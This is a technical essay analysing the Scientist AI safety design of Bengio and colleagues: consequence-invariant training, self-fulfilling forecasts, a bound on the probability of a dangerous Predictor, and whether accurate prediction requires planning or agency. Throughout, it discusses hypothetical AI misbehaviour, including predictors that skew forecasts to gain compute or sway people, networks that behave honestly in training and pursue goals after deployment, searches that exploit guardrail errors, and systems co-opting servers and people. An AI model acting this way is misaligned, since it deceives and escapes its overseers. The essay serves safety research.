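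Bengio and colleagues recommend wider safety margins and withholding the answer in uncertain cases. This works if the network's probabilities reflect its unreliability. Log loss encourages caution on hard queries that appear in training, because a confident mistake has a much higher loss than an answer of 0.5. On an unfamiliar query, however, the heuristic that produces a wrong answer may also assign that answer too high a probability.

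Millidge argues that an amortized network may generalize badly, but its behaviour should stay close to what it learned, whereas a direct optimizer with enough computation can depart from its past behaviour without limit. Millidge also accepts that for some problems, the best way to find the posterior may be to solve the problem directly, so training an amortized network could produce a direct optimizer inside it.

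Designers could instead train the network on more of the rare queries. That should improve accuracy, but it also weakens the argument that heuristics are good enough. If the hard queries in the earlier calculation made up a tenth of the training set, answering 0.5 on them would add 0.07 to the average loss, a thousand times as much as before. Any method that solved them, including search, would then reduce the loss by far more.

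The defender can also appeal to the Explainer, which moves much of the work on an unfamiliar query out of the forward pass. But a defender who relies on it concedes that some queries need extra computation when they arrive, and perhaps a search.

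## The case that a search for accurate posteriors has no goals of its own

Bengio and colleagues expect their safety argument to hold even if the Predictor searches when given a hard query, because ranking explanations does not require a preference about what happens in the world. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares such a predictor to the laws of physics. A very good simulator of those laws would forecast every outcome without preferring any of them.

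According to this argument, a system that pursues a difficult goal reliably produces an outcome that would almost never occur if nothing aimed at it. To find such a system, training needs a signal that shows when it is getting closer, and the design withholds that signal. Training therefore does not push the Predictor towards particular effects on the world, and Predictors that have harmful effects anyway are too rare for training to find by accident. Both claims can hold however much the network computes, although some critics argue that choosing what to compute is already a kind of agency.

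### What the training rule forbids

Consequence-invariant training forbids rewarding, penalizing, ranking or selecting a Predictor for the effects of its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. This rule covers the loss, the weight updates and the choice of which saved copy of the network to keep. It also applies to good effects, so engineers may not reward a Predictor for preventing accidents.

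The restriction on saved copies, or checkpoints, is easy to overlook. Suppose a factory tries out two checkpoints for a month, using each to predict whether failed pumps will run again. Checkpoint A gives a grinding pump the correct probability of 0.45, but checkpoint B gives it almost zero, and mechanics who see B's forecast scrap the pump without trying a reset. B's forecasts nearly always come true, so B has the lower loss. An engineer who chose B on these results would be selecting for influence over the mechanics, even though no one designed B to influence anyone.

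In the talk, Bengio also rules out rewarding a network for reducing the errors it could expect to make after deployment. A network trained that way might learn to bias its predictions so that engineers give it more computing power.

The Predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of releasing a particular forecast. Developers may also add records of what happens after deployment to the data for a later training run. This leaves a slow loop in which forecasts change the factory and the factory's records train the next network. Bengio and colleagues reply that each run uses a fixed dataset, so a network gains nothing in training by manipulating future data. They also rule out using deployment outcomes to select future Predictors. A developer who abandoned a design because customers disliked its forecasts would break this condition.

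The formal version of the rule relies on symmetry. Some relabellings of possible futures leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that no one has flipped yet. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike.

In the paper's example, a marker moves along a number line one step at a time. Publishing a forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 for a step to the right makes that the true chance of the step, so every forecast in this range is accurate. A predictor could therefore steer the marker to +5 with accurate forecasts, by giving a rightward step a probability of 3/4 whenever the marker is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above. A predictor that is unchanged when left and right swap can't do this, because any pull to the right at +3 must come with an equal pull to the left at −3. As the paper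 acknowledges, such a predictor could still steer the marker to 0, which stays in place under the swap.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry. A partly trained network almost certainly lacks it, so they require it only of the training process. They have not yet worked out exactly how the formal rule relates to the plain one, and they accept that one could hardly certify that a network's training complied by observing the network's behaviour.

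### Forecasts that change what they forecast

One forum dispute concerned whether a loss measured on the real world rewards influence when no gradient passes through the world. Suppose mechanics try harder when a forecast is encouraging, so publishing a restart probability of q makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.6q. Ordinary training treats the collected outcomes as fixed and moves the forecast towards the observed frequency. A forecast of 0.8 leads to a frequency of 0.68, a forecast of 0.68 leads to 0.608, and repeated retraining settles at 0.5. The forecast then matches the true probability, but its expected loss is 0.693, the highest possible for an accurate forecast of a yes-or-no question.

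A method that also took account of how the forecast affects the mechanics would minimize

L(q) = −(0.2 + 0.6q) log q − (0.8 − 0.6q) log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at about q = 0.835 and, by symmetry, at 0.165. At 0.835 the true probability is only 0.70, so the forecast is wrong, but the loss has fallen to 0.665 because the outcome has become easier to predict. This method therefore rewards influence over the outcome, while ordinary training does not, because it never calculates how the mechanics would respond to a different forecast.

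One participant proposed judging predictors by regret, meaning their loss minus that of the best predictor for the world they create. A predictor that makes the world easier to predict lowers both losses and so gains nothing. An opponent replied that a predictor could bring its regret to zero by filling the world with noise, so that no predictor could do better. The first participant answered that training would not converge on this strategy, because as long as some signal remained, gradient descent would improve the prediction of that signal rather than add noise.

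The opponent's stronger argument does not depend on feedback from the world. A network with a goal could predict honestly throughout training and act on the goal only after deployment, so it would have the same loss on a fixed dataset as an honest predictor. The first participant replied that a network that crashes after deployment could have the same training loss too, and saw no reason to expect the goal-directed one in particular. Gradient descent would also have to pass through partly formed versions of the goal-directed network that sometimes mistook training for deployment. Their distorted answers would raise the loss, so training would weaken the mechanism that produced them.

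Searching over explanations is a general method, and so is reasoning from a goal to the steps that would achieve it. The opponent singled out goal-directed networks because hard domains reward general methods, but that is a stronger reason to expect learned search than to expect search over effects on the world.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested avoiding self-fulfilling forecasts by asking the Scientist AI about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. One forum critic objected that this would make the predictions less accurate, because people consult a predictor to act on its answers. In the 2026 design, the forecast must instead remain correct after its release. For the pump, this means solving q = 0.2 + 0.6q, which again gives 0.5. On the number line, many forecasts qualify, and accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them. Bengio and colleagues require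 code outside the network to make that choice, using explicit criteria that people can audit.

### The safety bound

Even if training doesn't reward influence, it might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The 2026 paper bounds the probability of this for a harm that the designers specify. In deployment, the Predictor estimates how much releasing each answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of the harm. A guardrail withholds the answer if the estimated increase reaches a threshold. Log-odds are log[p/(1 − p)], so a rise in probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raises them by about 2.3.

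A Predictor counts as dangerous if, under the exact posterior, deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit. The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so a Predictor would have to underestimate the risk on many queries to cause a harm that takes many steps.

The proof sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands of nearly equal loss. At any step of training,

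P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the highest share of dangerous networks in any band when networks are randomly initialized. C is the largest factor by which training can raise the dangerous share within any band. If R is one in a million and C is 50, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most 1 in 20,000.

After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most C × R. The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is an average of these shares, weighted by how likely training is to end in each band, so it can't exceed C × R either. Training normally moves networks from high-loss bands to low-loss ones, but the bound weakens only if training concentrates on dangerous Predictors within a band.

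| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Theorem |
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R | Theorem, assuming a finite C exists |
| R is small | Geometric argument, with no proof for any specific harm |
| C is small | Assumption, motivated by consequence-invariant training |
| Deploying the exact posterior behind the guardrail is safe | Assumption |

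A finite C guarantees very little by itself, since it could still be large enough to push the bound above 1. With unlimited training, the Predictor would converge to the posterior and the last assumption in the table would make it safe, whatever the values of C and R. The bound is needed for networks that have not converged.

The argument also depends heavily on the last assumption. Many releases could each stay below the guardrail's threshold and still add up to serious harm, so designers would have to check the safety of the whole deployment. This definition also uses the posterior to determine what is dangerous, so a hazard that isn't evident in the data would not make a Predictor dangerous under it.

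### Ten harmful directions among ten thousand

The case for a small R is that harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio illustrates this with Go. If only one move in a hundred is good enough and a win takes a hundred good moves, a random player wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper gives the example of a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each user. If 1% of Predictors make any given safety error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper uses these numbers only for illustration, and its theorem does not assume independence.

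An appendix replaces this count with geometry. Each Predictor's errors, one for each query, serve as its coordinates, so with 10,000 queries a Predictor is a point in 10,000-dimensional space. If the loss is the sum of the squared errors, all Predictors with the same loss lie on a sphere.

Now suppose ten of these dimensions are relevant to the harm. Let v be the share of a Predictor's total squared error that falls in those ten. Its average over the sphere is 10/10,000, or 0.001. Suppose harm requires v to be at least 0.01, ten times the average. If Predictors are spread evenly over the sphere, the paper's formula gives

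P(v ≥ 0.01) ≤ exp[−(10,000/2) × D]

D = 0.01 log(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.01407

The exponent is 5,000 × 0.01407, or about 70.3, so the dangerous share is below e⁻⁷⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻³¹. When 10,000 errors contribute equally on average, ten chosen in advance are extremely unlikely to account for ten times their usual share.

The bound is very sensitive to the threshold. If harm required v to be only 0.005, it would be about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and at 0.002 it would be 14%. No one has worked out the threshold for a real harm.

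It is also sensitive to the assumption that Predictors are spread evenly. Bengio and colleagues warn that the exponent can collapse if harmful deviations align with flat, high-volume directions, in which Predictors can differ a great deal while their loss hardly changes. Suppose the loss gives squared errors on the ten harm-relevant queries a tenth of the weight it gives the rest. Squared errors on those queries can then be ten times as large for the same loss, which raises the average v to about 0.01. Roughly 43% of the Predictors in the band then exceed the threshold, up from less than one in 10³⁰.

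To prevent this, the design requires that training give substantial weight to safety-relevant queries. These must include every query whose answer could change the probability of the harm, and designers would need a way to identify them in advance.

### One mechanism, many errors

Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an inner optimizer that pursues goals the loss never rewarded. They argue that the harm requires a coordinated pattern of errors, whether the errors come from such an optimizer or from ordinary approximation, and that such patterns are rare at every level of loss.

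They also argue that the Predictor's lack of memory between queries makes a long plan harder to carry out. An optimizer working through the Explainer's statements would also have to reveal its aims or give contradictory probabilities, which would raise the loss. They concede that a network might have internal representations that no statement expresses, so an optimizer could give coherent explanations while distorting safety-critical answers. Their remaining defense in this case is that coordinated errors are rare.

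But errors that share a cause can occur together far more often than independent errors would. Suppose a factory has three pumps, each of which fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one day in a million. If the pumps share a power line that goes down on one day in a thousand, they fail together about a thousand times as often. All of a network's answers depend on the same weights, so a single mechanism in them could lower thousands of harm estimates at once.

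In the chatbot example, the probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ assumes that the errors are independent. It is about the chance of guessing 66,000 random bits, or 8 kilobytes. Suppose, as a crude model, that a mechanism's probability at initialization halves with each bit needed to specify it. A 100-bit mechanism that caused all 10,000 errors would then have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. This is still tiny, but it would stay the same if the chatbot had a million users, whereas the probability for independent errors would shrink with every user added.

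This doesn't refute the theorem, because R is defined over real randomly initialized networks. The appendix also allows for departures from the even spread. Besides the sparsity exponent, its bound includes terms for the number of harmful patterns, the way initialization distorts the spread, and the concentration that training adds. Compact mechanisms would make these terms larger. Bengio and colleagues expect the number of patterns and the effect of training to depend on the number of independent harm-relevant errors, not on the far larger number of queries. In the worked case, however, the terms would cancel the exponent if they added up to 70, or seven for each of the ten harmful directions. So even if the terms grow only in proportion to the number of harmful dimensions, the constant of proportionality must also be small enough.

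A defender can point out that a mechanism that lowered every harm estimate would also do so on training queries, which would raise the loss, and gradient descent would correct it. To persist through training, the mechanism would have to act only in situations that training rarely covers, and the need to recognize those situations would make it longer and therefore rarer.

However, a mechanism could fit this description without having a goal. Suppose the network judges many kinds of harm using one shared feature, which works in training but fails for a new type of chemical plant. Thousands of safety judgments would then be wrong together. The paper excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes from its guarantee, but these mistakes would be honest and still coordinated, because they come from shared weights. If they led to enough harm, the network would count as dangerous under the paper's definition.

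The paper suggests training many Predictors, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small. Because the search might miss some, finding none would not confirm the claim. Researchers could also test whether gradients or other quantities available to the training algorithm predict which Predictors are dangerous. If they do, training could concentrate on dangerous Predictors even without rewarding harm.

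### Where prediction ends and agency begins

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues contrasted a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier trained on log loss. In a forum discussion of the paper, Raymond D thought this distinction between agents and predictors was too sharp. In this view, a network that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as someone treats its outputs as moves, even though the network itself has not changed.

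Raymond D also doubted that a system that generates hypotheses about the world would be unaware of its own situation, since a powerful one would probably form hypotheses about itself. Mismatches between its world model and reality could then function like persistent goals. A model that had learned to predict deceptive people might also apply that knowledge to itself. Ordinary training on prediction could therefore build most of the machinery for deception, which makes it harder to treat that machinery as a rare accident.

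One reply, offered as a personal view, ranked training signals by how much they depend on outcomes. The highest-ranked example was a system that takes many actions a second over several years and is trained on a company's stock price. The writer thought that such a system, if competent, would almost certainly be a powerful agent. Reinforcement learning for the language models of the time ranked many steps lower, because it rewarded outcomes over shorter periods and with less contact with the outside world. Systems whose loss depends directly on their outputs ranked lowest. The writer considered them much less likely to become agents, because training has not selected their behaviour for its effects.

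The writer conceded that an agent could still arise at the bottom of this ranking, either by accident or because the system learned from an agent's outputs. The second possibility matters for Scientist AI, which learns largely from text that people wrote in pursuit of their own goals. Scientist AI is meant to address this by separating facts from communication acts. Raymond D accepted the ranking and agreed that the proposals push away from agency, but expected them to fail at superhuman capability levels.

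Another participant pointed out that the ranking compares systems trained with equal computation, whereas developers usually aim for a given level of ability. If training without outcomes needs much more computation to reach that level, the extra computation might restore some of the agency. The participant also imagined drawing a network's weights at random until its loss was low. This procedure involves no feedback from the world, yet the participant did not think people would consider it safer. The example applies to the 2026 bound because R is the share of random networks with a given loss that are dangerous.

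Bengio now accepts that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio explained that a predictor can estimate how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal, and that these estimates can then be used to choose actions. LawZero plans to build agents this way. Bengio also warned that if the part that chooses actions is trained separately from the guardrail and is capable enough, it could find actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe, much as people find prompts that defeat a language model's safeguards.

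In that case, the search for actions would pick out scattered errors in the Predictor and combine them, so the errors would not need to be coordinated. The 2026 bound does not cover this, since it excludes adversarial queries and agents built on top of the Predictor. As a remedy, Bengio proposes that the system estimate how reliable each of its probabilities is and reject questions it can't answer reliably. Those estimates would have to be accurate even on the inputs the search had selected.

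## The case that choosing what to compute is the beginning of agency

A defender of Scientist AI can accept that the Predictor searches, as long as the search ranks only explanations. Some critics reply that a hard query has too many explanations to examine, so the network must also choose which to examine, and choosing well means taking steps because of where they lead. On this view, a strong predictor already chooses means to an end, even if the end is only an accurate answer.

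### The value of a computation

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the mathematics of metareasoning, or choosing which computations to perform, to 1968, when J. E. Matheson noted that decision theory can be applied to computations as well as actions. That same year, I. J. Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search this way. Good later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that choose their computations optimally before acting. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then extended the theory to sequences of computations and applied it to the board game Othello, where their program searched thirteen times as efficiently as a standard method.

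The central quantity is the value of a computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines as the expected improvement in the decision from performing it and continuing optimally, minus the penalties for all the computations involved. An ideal reasoner stops when no computation has a positive value.

A predictor's decision is the probability it outputs, and log loss measures how good that decision is. Suppose a network gives a pump a 0.5 chance of restarting, so its expected loss is 0.693 nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. It could analyse the pump's vibration record, which would move the estimate to 0.9 or 0.1, or the humidity record, which would move it to 0.6 or 0.4. Each computation carries a penalty equivalent to 0.05 nats.

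| Computation | New estimate | Expected loss afterwards | Reduction in loss | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration record | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.318 |
| Humidity record | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.673 | 0.020 | −0.030 |

The two results of each computation are equally likely, because the average of the possible new estimates must equal the current one. If that average were higher, the network should already have raised its estimate. The network can therefore calculate that the vibration record is worth analysing without being able to predict the result.

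Hay and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. Perfect information about the pump would remove all 0.693 nats, so with a penalty of 0.05 per computation, the ideal reasoner performs fewer than 14 computations on average. It may perform many more on a particular query if the results keep cancelling out.

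Choosing what to compute also takes computation. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studies how to divide limited resources between planning a solution and carrying it out. Working out exactly how useful a computation would be can take longer than performing it, so practical systems rely on estimates.

### Looking more than one step ahead

One way to estimate a computation's value that takes little compute is to treat it as if it were the last. Hay and colleagues call this the myopic policy. They prove that whenever the policy performs a computation, an ideal reasoner would too. But the policy often stops too early, because changing a decision can take several computations.

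Suppose the pump restarts only if two valves are in the same position, both open or both shut. Each valve is equally likely to be open or shut, and the network can compute each position from the maintenance log for a penalty of 0.05. Knowing one position leaves the chance of a restart at 0.5, so the myopic value of either computation is −0.05, and a network that chooses by myopic value does neither. Doing both determines whether the pump restarts, for a net gain of 0.693 − 0.10 = 0.593. To choose both, a network must either evaluate the sequence of computations by its result, which is planning, or have learned from similar queries that the two positions are useful only together.

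A fixed ranking of computations won't always work either. In an example from Hay and colleagues, a reasoner chooses among three options. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. Learning the value of either of the first two subtracts 0.2 from the reasoner's payoff. If the third option is worth very little, the reasoner should investigate the first. If the third is worth 1, the reasoner should investigate the second. The best computation therefore depends on the value of the third option, even though neither computation provides any information about it.

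Simple rules can still capture much of the benefit. In one simulation, seven agents each drew a fixed number of samples, between one and nine, from a small probabilistic model before deciding. An eighth agent used a rule with five cases to choose the number, ranging from fifteen when each sample carried a small penalty to one when it carried a large one, and did better than the other seven. In another study, a rule that chose among three sorting algorithms by the length of the list was faster than any one of them alone. Neither rule calculates the value of a computation or would help with a different problem.

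These results support part of the critics' case. Ideal metareasoning sometimes requires planning, but good performance on a familiar kind of problem may require only a short rule.

### Predicting people who plan

In a forum exchange, alignment researchers discussed how a system could predict someone who is making a plan. Simulating the person at the level of physics would take far too much computation. The system might instead infer the person's goal and use its own planning ability to predict what they will do.

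One participant offered a broader argument without being fully convinced by it. People answer hard questions by using some thoughts to decide what to think about next. A mathematician breaks a problem into parts, and a system that predicts the mathematician's answer might have to do the same, though not necessarily with the same parts. If it chose unhelpful parts, it would need a huge amount of hardware. So a system that could predict the outcome of two weeks of thinking would have to plan its own computation at least as competently as the mathematician plans their thinking. The participant thought the argument was weaker for a minute of thinking, because pattern recognition might be able to predict the outcome.

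The participant worried that such a system might be good at planning but mediocre at working out people's goals. It could then predict well in training but occasionally output a plan for the wrong objective in use. The participant agreed that a very accurate predictor would be safe, but thought a fairly accurate one might not be.

The main respondent expected an approximate model of human thinking to be enough. A network can learn to predict the weather without built-in knowledge of weather, and it might learn to predict planners the same way. The respondent also distinguished the claim that predicting planners requires planning from the claim that predicting anything requires some prioritization. They doubted that designers would need a deep theory of decision-making for this prioritization.

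The first participant conceded much of this. Training might produce a competent planner even if nobody understood how it worked, and primitive planning would be enough for many tasks. For example, a weather forecaster could use a network to choose which simulations to run, and train it on how much each simulation affected the forecast's accuracy. The participant did not expect primitive planning to be enough for predicting a person who does novel research for more than an hour.

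Another participant argued that training would tend to correct flawed planning. If a model plans badly, a closely related model that plans better will also predict better, and training will favour the better planner once some examples distinguish the two. This correction works only for flaws that affect the model's answers during training.

After these concessions, the argument applies mainly to the hardest queries, and it is mainly about competence. A system that misjudges a mathematician's goal gives a wrong prediction, but this does not mean the system has a goal of its own.

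### Learning when to stop

A network can learn how long to compute without calculating the value of each step. Suppose it applies the same layers repeatedly and, after each round, outputs a probability of stopping. Its training loss is the log loss of its answer plus 0.05 for every round it uses. On one kind of query, the expected log loss changes as follows.

| Rounds | Expected log loss | Charge for rounds | Total |
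|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The third round reduces the log loss by 0.04 but adds a penalty of 0.05, so training favours stopping after the second. On an easier query, where the first round brings the loss close to zero, training favours stopping there. The network acts roughly as if it had compared the benefit of each round with its penalty, but it may have learned only which patterns of activation usually mean that another round won't help.

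This rule controls how long the network computes but not what it computes. Choosing among many lines of reasoning is harder, and the valve example shows that it can require looking ahead. A network could learn both kinds of choice from the same loss. The penalty for each round is fixed throughout training, so the network gains nothing from behaviour that might make computation cheaper in the outside world.

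### Two dangers of managing computation

Researchers who favour predictive systems also expect them to manage their own computation. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which is about using language models safely as predictors, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out that a model predicting what will appear on a web forum tomorrow can't simulate the whole world in equal detail and has to concentrate on the relevant parts. They think that all practical, competent predictors probably need planning machinery for this, which would make them mesa-optimizers "in some capacity". They are fairly hopeful about keeping the internal objective on prediction, because prediction is a simple objective to specify in a network that already models the world.

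The first danger they describe is that a predictor may search over programs and run a harmful one. Suppose a query asks for the next values in a long record of market prices. The network might look for a program that reproduces the record and use it to continue the series. If the best program it finds is a planner with other aims, the network will run that planner. An aligned agent would avoid this so as not to create a misaligned system, but a pure predictor has no preference against creating one.

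*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that the model could help audit its own searches. This works only if models can audit such searches before they can run them. Developers could also rely more on written reasoning, where each forward pass does too little computation to search over programs. The danger therefore seems greater for a system that links many passes.

The second danger is that a predictor may treat the rest of the world as one more computing resource. A system that is good at directing its own computation might also start to optimize servers, laboratories and people to improve its predictions. To rule this out, developers would need to be confident that the system draws the right boundary between itself and the world. Hubinger, Jermyn and their co-authors think this is very difficult to check from behaviour, at least without deceiving the system about its situation. They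 hope that the right boundary is the more natural one for a network to learn, or that tools for inspecting the network's internals will help.

### Mesa-induction and the Scientist AI reply

In another forum discussion, one participant said that language-model training already finds a mesa-optimizer that learns from the text it receives. Another preferred to distinguish mesa-optimizers from "mere mesa-induction", in which the trained network contains a learned process for drawing inferences. The second participant accepted that good reasoning involves agency in principle, especially when time is limited, but said that a network that plans ahead could still be purely epistemic in a relevant sense, meaning that its plans serve only to work out what to believe. The first participant had never meant to imply agency and was happy to adopt the term "mesa-induction".

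The distinction depends on the purpose of a network's choices. In the pump example, a mesa-inducer would analyse the vibration record to improve its estimate, and it would have no preference about whether the pump restarts. However, researchers do not have a good general definition of "purely epistemic", so it would be hard to certify that a network fits that description.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues try to enforce a similar distinction when the system uses outside tools, such as databases and simulations. They allow a tool call only when it reduces the approximation error on the current query. The Predictor may use the result only as information to condition on, and training must not teach it to influence the world through its calls. If a trained component selects the calls, it should be judged by how much they improve the training objective.

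The paper states this standard only for tools, but it could also apply to computation inside the network. Engineers can inspect the code that approves a database search, but they can't directly write a rule for how a network selects among its activations. They can only train the network with a loss that rewards accuracy on each query and then try to find out what it has learned.

A result from Go shows why it also matters that the Predictor keeps no memory between queries. Hay and colleagues built a program that estimated the value of running more simulated games, stopped early when that value was low, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. At its best setting, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of games against a standard search program. Saving simulations trades accuracy on the current move for accuracy on later ones. A predictor with a similar budget would have to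 make the same trade between queries, but one with no memory can't save computation for later queries.

These measures weaken the second danger, because a predictor that optimizes only for the current query gains nothing from computers that will arrive next month. They do less about the first, because a harmful program that fits the price record well also reduces the error on the current query and so would pass the test. Its working memory would disappear when the query ended, but the same weights could find the program again the next time a similar query arrived.

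### From ranking computations to preferring outcomes

The critics first claim that a predictor with limited computation must choose what to compute. This claim is well supported for queries with far more explanations than the network can examine. Training may fix many of these choices in advance by shaping which features the network detects, but some will depend on the query.

The next claim, that good choices can require planning, also has support. The valves are a simple example, and the theorems about the myopic policy show that looking one step ahead is not always enough. It is less clear how often this matters in practice, since short rules did well in the simulations.

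Whether such planning amounts to agency depends on the definition. A network that searches for the sequences of computations that most reduce its expected error would be a mesa-optimizer under the definition in the 2019 paper that introduced the term. It would not be goal-directed in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because the outcomes it ranks are states of its own estimate, not of its environment.

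The argument's unsupported step is from ranking computations to having preferences about the world, though the mathematics of metareasoning gives one reason to take it seriously. Hay and colleagues adapted their framework from a branch of statistics in which the evidence might be physical samples from a batch of products. This framework treats experiments and computations alike, because both use resources and are expected to improve a decision. *Learning to select computations* distinguishes them by assuming that computations "have no external effects", but this assumption may not hold for a trained network.

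Even so, a network would need more than a general method for ranking computations. It would also need a way to affect the world, an understanding of how its outputs do so, and a score that counts benefits beyond the current query. In a single forward pass, it can affect the world only through its answer. Suppose the correct probability of a restart is 0.45, but an answer of 0.9 would persuade engineers to buy more computers. The false answer raises the expected loss on this query from 0.688 to 1.314 nats. If the extra computers lowered the loss by 0.01 nats on each of the next thousand queries, the total reduction would be 10 nats, so a network that scored answers by long-run accuracy would give the false answer. In consequence-invariant training on fixed data, the false answer incurs the extra 0.626 nats but never produces the later reduction, which pushes the network towards a score that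 covers one query at a time.

As with the goal-directed network discussed earlier, a broader score could match the narrow one throughout training. The need to allocate computation does not make this likely, because planning for one query does not require the network to aim for accuracy on the next.

Tool calls make the step from choosing computations to agency easier, because they let the system act on the world before it answers. Renting a thousand servers, sending a message or starting an experiment could reduce the error on the current query, so the test that Bengio and colleagues propose would not by itself exclude these actions. Their design therefore also needs the explicit limits that they assign to code outside the network.

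Planning machinery could also make dangerous predictors less rare, even if it has no preferences itself. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that gradient descent might repurpose the machinery a network uses to predict people who plan, especially if developers later add reinforcement learning. In the crude model used earlier, each bit needed to describe a mechanism halves its probability, so a 100-bit mechanism has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Suppose 80 of those bits describe a general planner that every network with a low loss must contain. The safety bound compares networks with similar losses, so only the other 20 bits distinguish the dangerous networks, whose share rises to about one in a million. If low loss requires only a collection of narrow rules for allocating computation, there is no general planner to reuse, and the share stays close to 10⁻³⁰.

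## Whether hard posterior queries require computation fitted to each case

The arguments about learned search and metareasoning both depend on the premise that some queries need a lot of computation after they arrive. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, supports this for the worst cases. It gives much less support to the further claim that a network would have to search.

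### What the hardness results cover

A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would also give an efficient way to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The standard assumption is that no such method exists. As *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) recounts, Cooper showed that computing exact probabilities in large networks of linked variables is NP-hard, and Dagum and Luby showed that even crude approximation can be intractable.

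To see why approximation doesn't help, suppose a control panel has 100 switches, each equally likely to be on or off. An alarm sounds only if their settings meet a long list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is on or switch 8 is off". Given that the alarm has sounded, a predictor estimates the probability that a particular switch is on, always with an error below 0.5. We start with switch 1. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the true probability is above zero, so some setting that meets the conditions has switch 1 on. If the estimate is lower, some such setting has switch 1 off. We fix switch 1 in that position, add this to the evidence and ask about switch 2. After 100 queries we have a setting that meets every condition, and finding one is a standard NP-hard problem.

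Amortization does not avoid this difficulty. Complexity theorists also expect that no network of practical size could answer all such queries, no matter how much computation went into choosing its weights.

But the result is only that every efficient method fails on some queries, and those queries may be unusual. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) cites an efficient approximation method that Dagum and Luby published in 1997 for networks without extreme conditional probabilities. The alarm's conditional probabilities are all extreme (0 or 1), since each setting either triggers it or doesn't.

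Training also rarely includes such cases. If one setting in 10³⁰ triggers the alarm, a program that draws cases from the prior will never produce an alarm, so the loss doesn't train the network to handle one, even though a user can still ask about it. Consistent with this, *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) found that the remaining errors of PFNs lie mostly on inputs that are rare under the prior.

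*Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2011) shows that finding the best explanation, meaning the most probable setting of a chosen group of variables, is hard even to approximate on some networks where probabilities are easy to compute. A predictor that only reports averages can avoid this task. The Explainer comes closer to it because it has to pick out the few statements that matter, but it can propose several sets and doesn't need to find the best one.

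### A hidden rule over 20 switches

Suppose a lamp is wired to some of 20 switches and lights when an odd number of the connected ones are on. Nobody knows which switches are connected, so there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible rules, all equally likely beforehand. A network is given the lamp's state for several random switch settings and must output the probability that the lamp will light for a new setting.

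Suppose there are three switches, and the lamp lights when only switches 1 and 2 are on, and also when only 2 and 3 are on. Adding these observations cancels switch 2, so the lamp must stay dark when only 1 and 3 are on. For switch 1 alone, the observations leave two possible rules, one for each answer, so the probability is 0.5. The same holds for any number of switches. Either the new setting is a sum of observed ones, which determines the answer, or the remaining rules split exactly in half. With 20 switches and 20 observations, Gaussian elimination determines which case applies in at most about 20³, or 8,000, operations, without examining any particular rule, whereas testing every rule against every observation would take about 21 million tests.

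Now suppose the lamp shows the wrong state one time in ten. Cryptographers call this problem learning parity with noise, and *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) describes it as solving linear equations when each is true only with some probability. Running elimination once is no longer reliable, because adding observations together also adds their errors. A sum of k observations is correct with probability (1 + 0.8ᵏ)/2, which is 0.82 for two observations, 0.55 for ten and 0.506 for twenty.

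100 observations are still enough to identify the rule. The true rule matches about 90 of them and a typical wrong rule about 50. The chance that any of the million wrong rules matches 80 or more is below one in a thousand. A computer can score every rule and average over them only because there are so few.

| Version | Possible rules | Simple exact method | Approximate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 switches, no noise | 10⁶ | Linear algebra | 8,000 operations |
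| 20 switches, noise | 10⁶ | Score every rule | 100 million tests |
| 100 switches, no noise | 10³⁰ | Linear algebra | 1 million operations |
| 100 switches, 3 connected, noise | 161,700 | Score every rule | 16 million tests |
| 100 switches, noise | 10³⁰ | Score every rule | Over 10³² tests |

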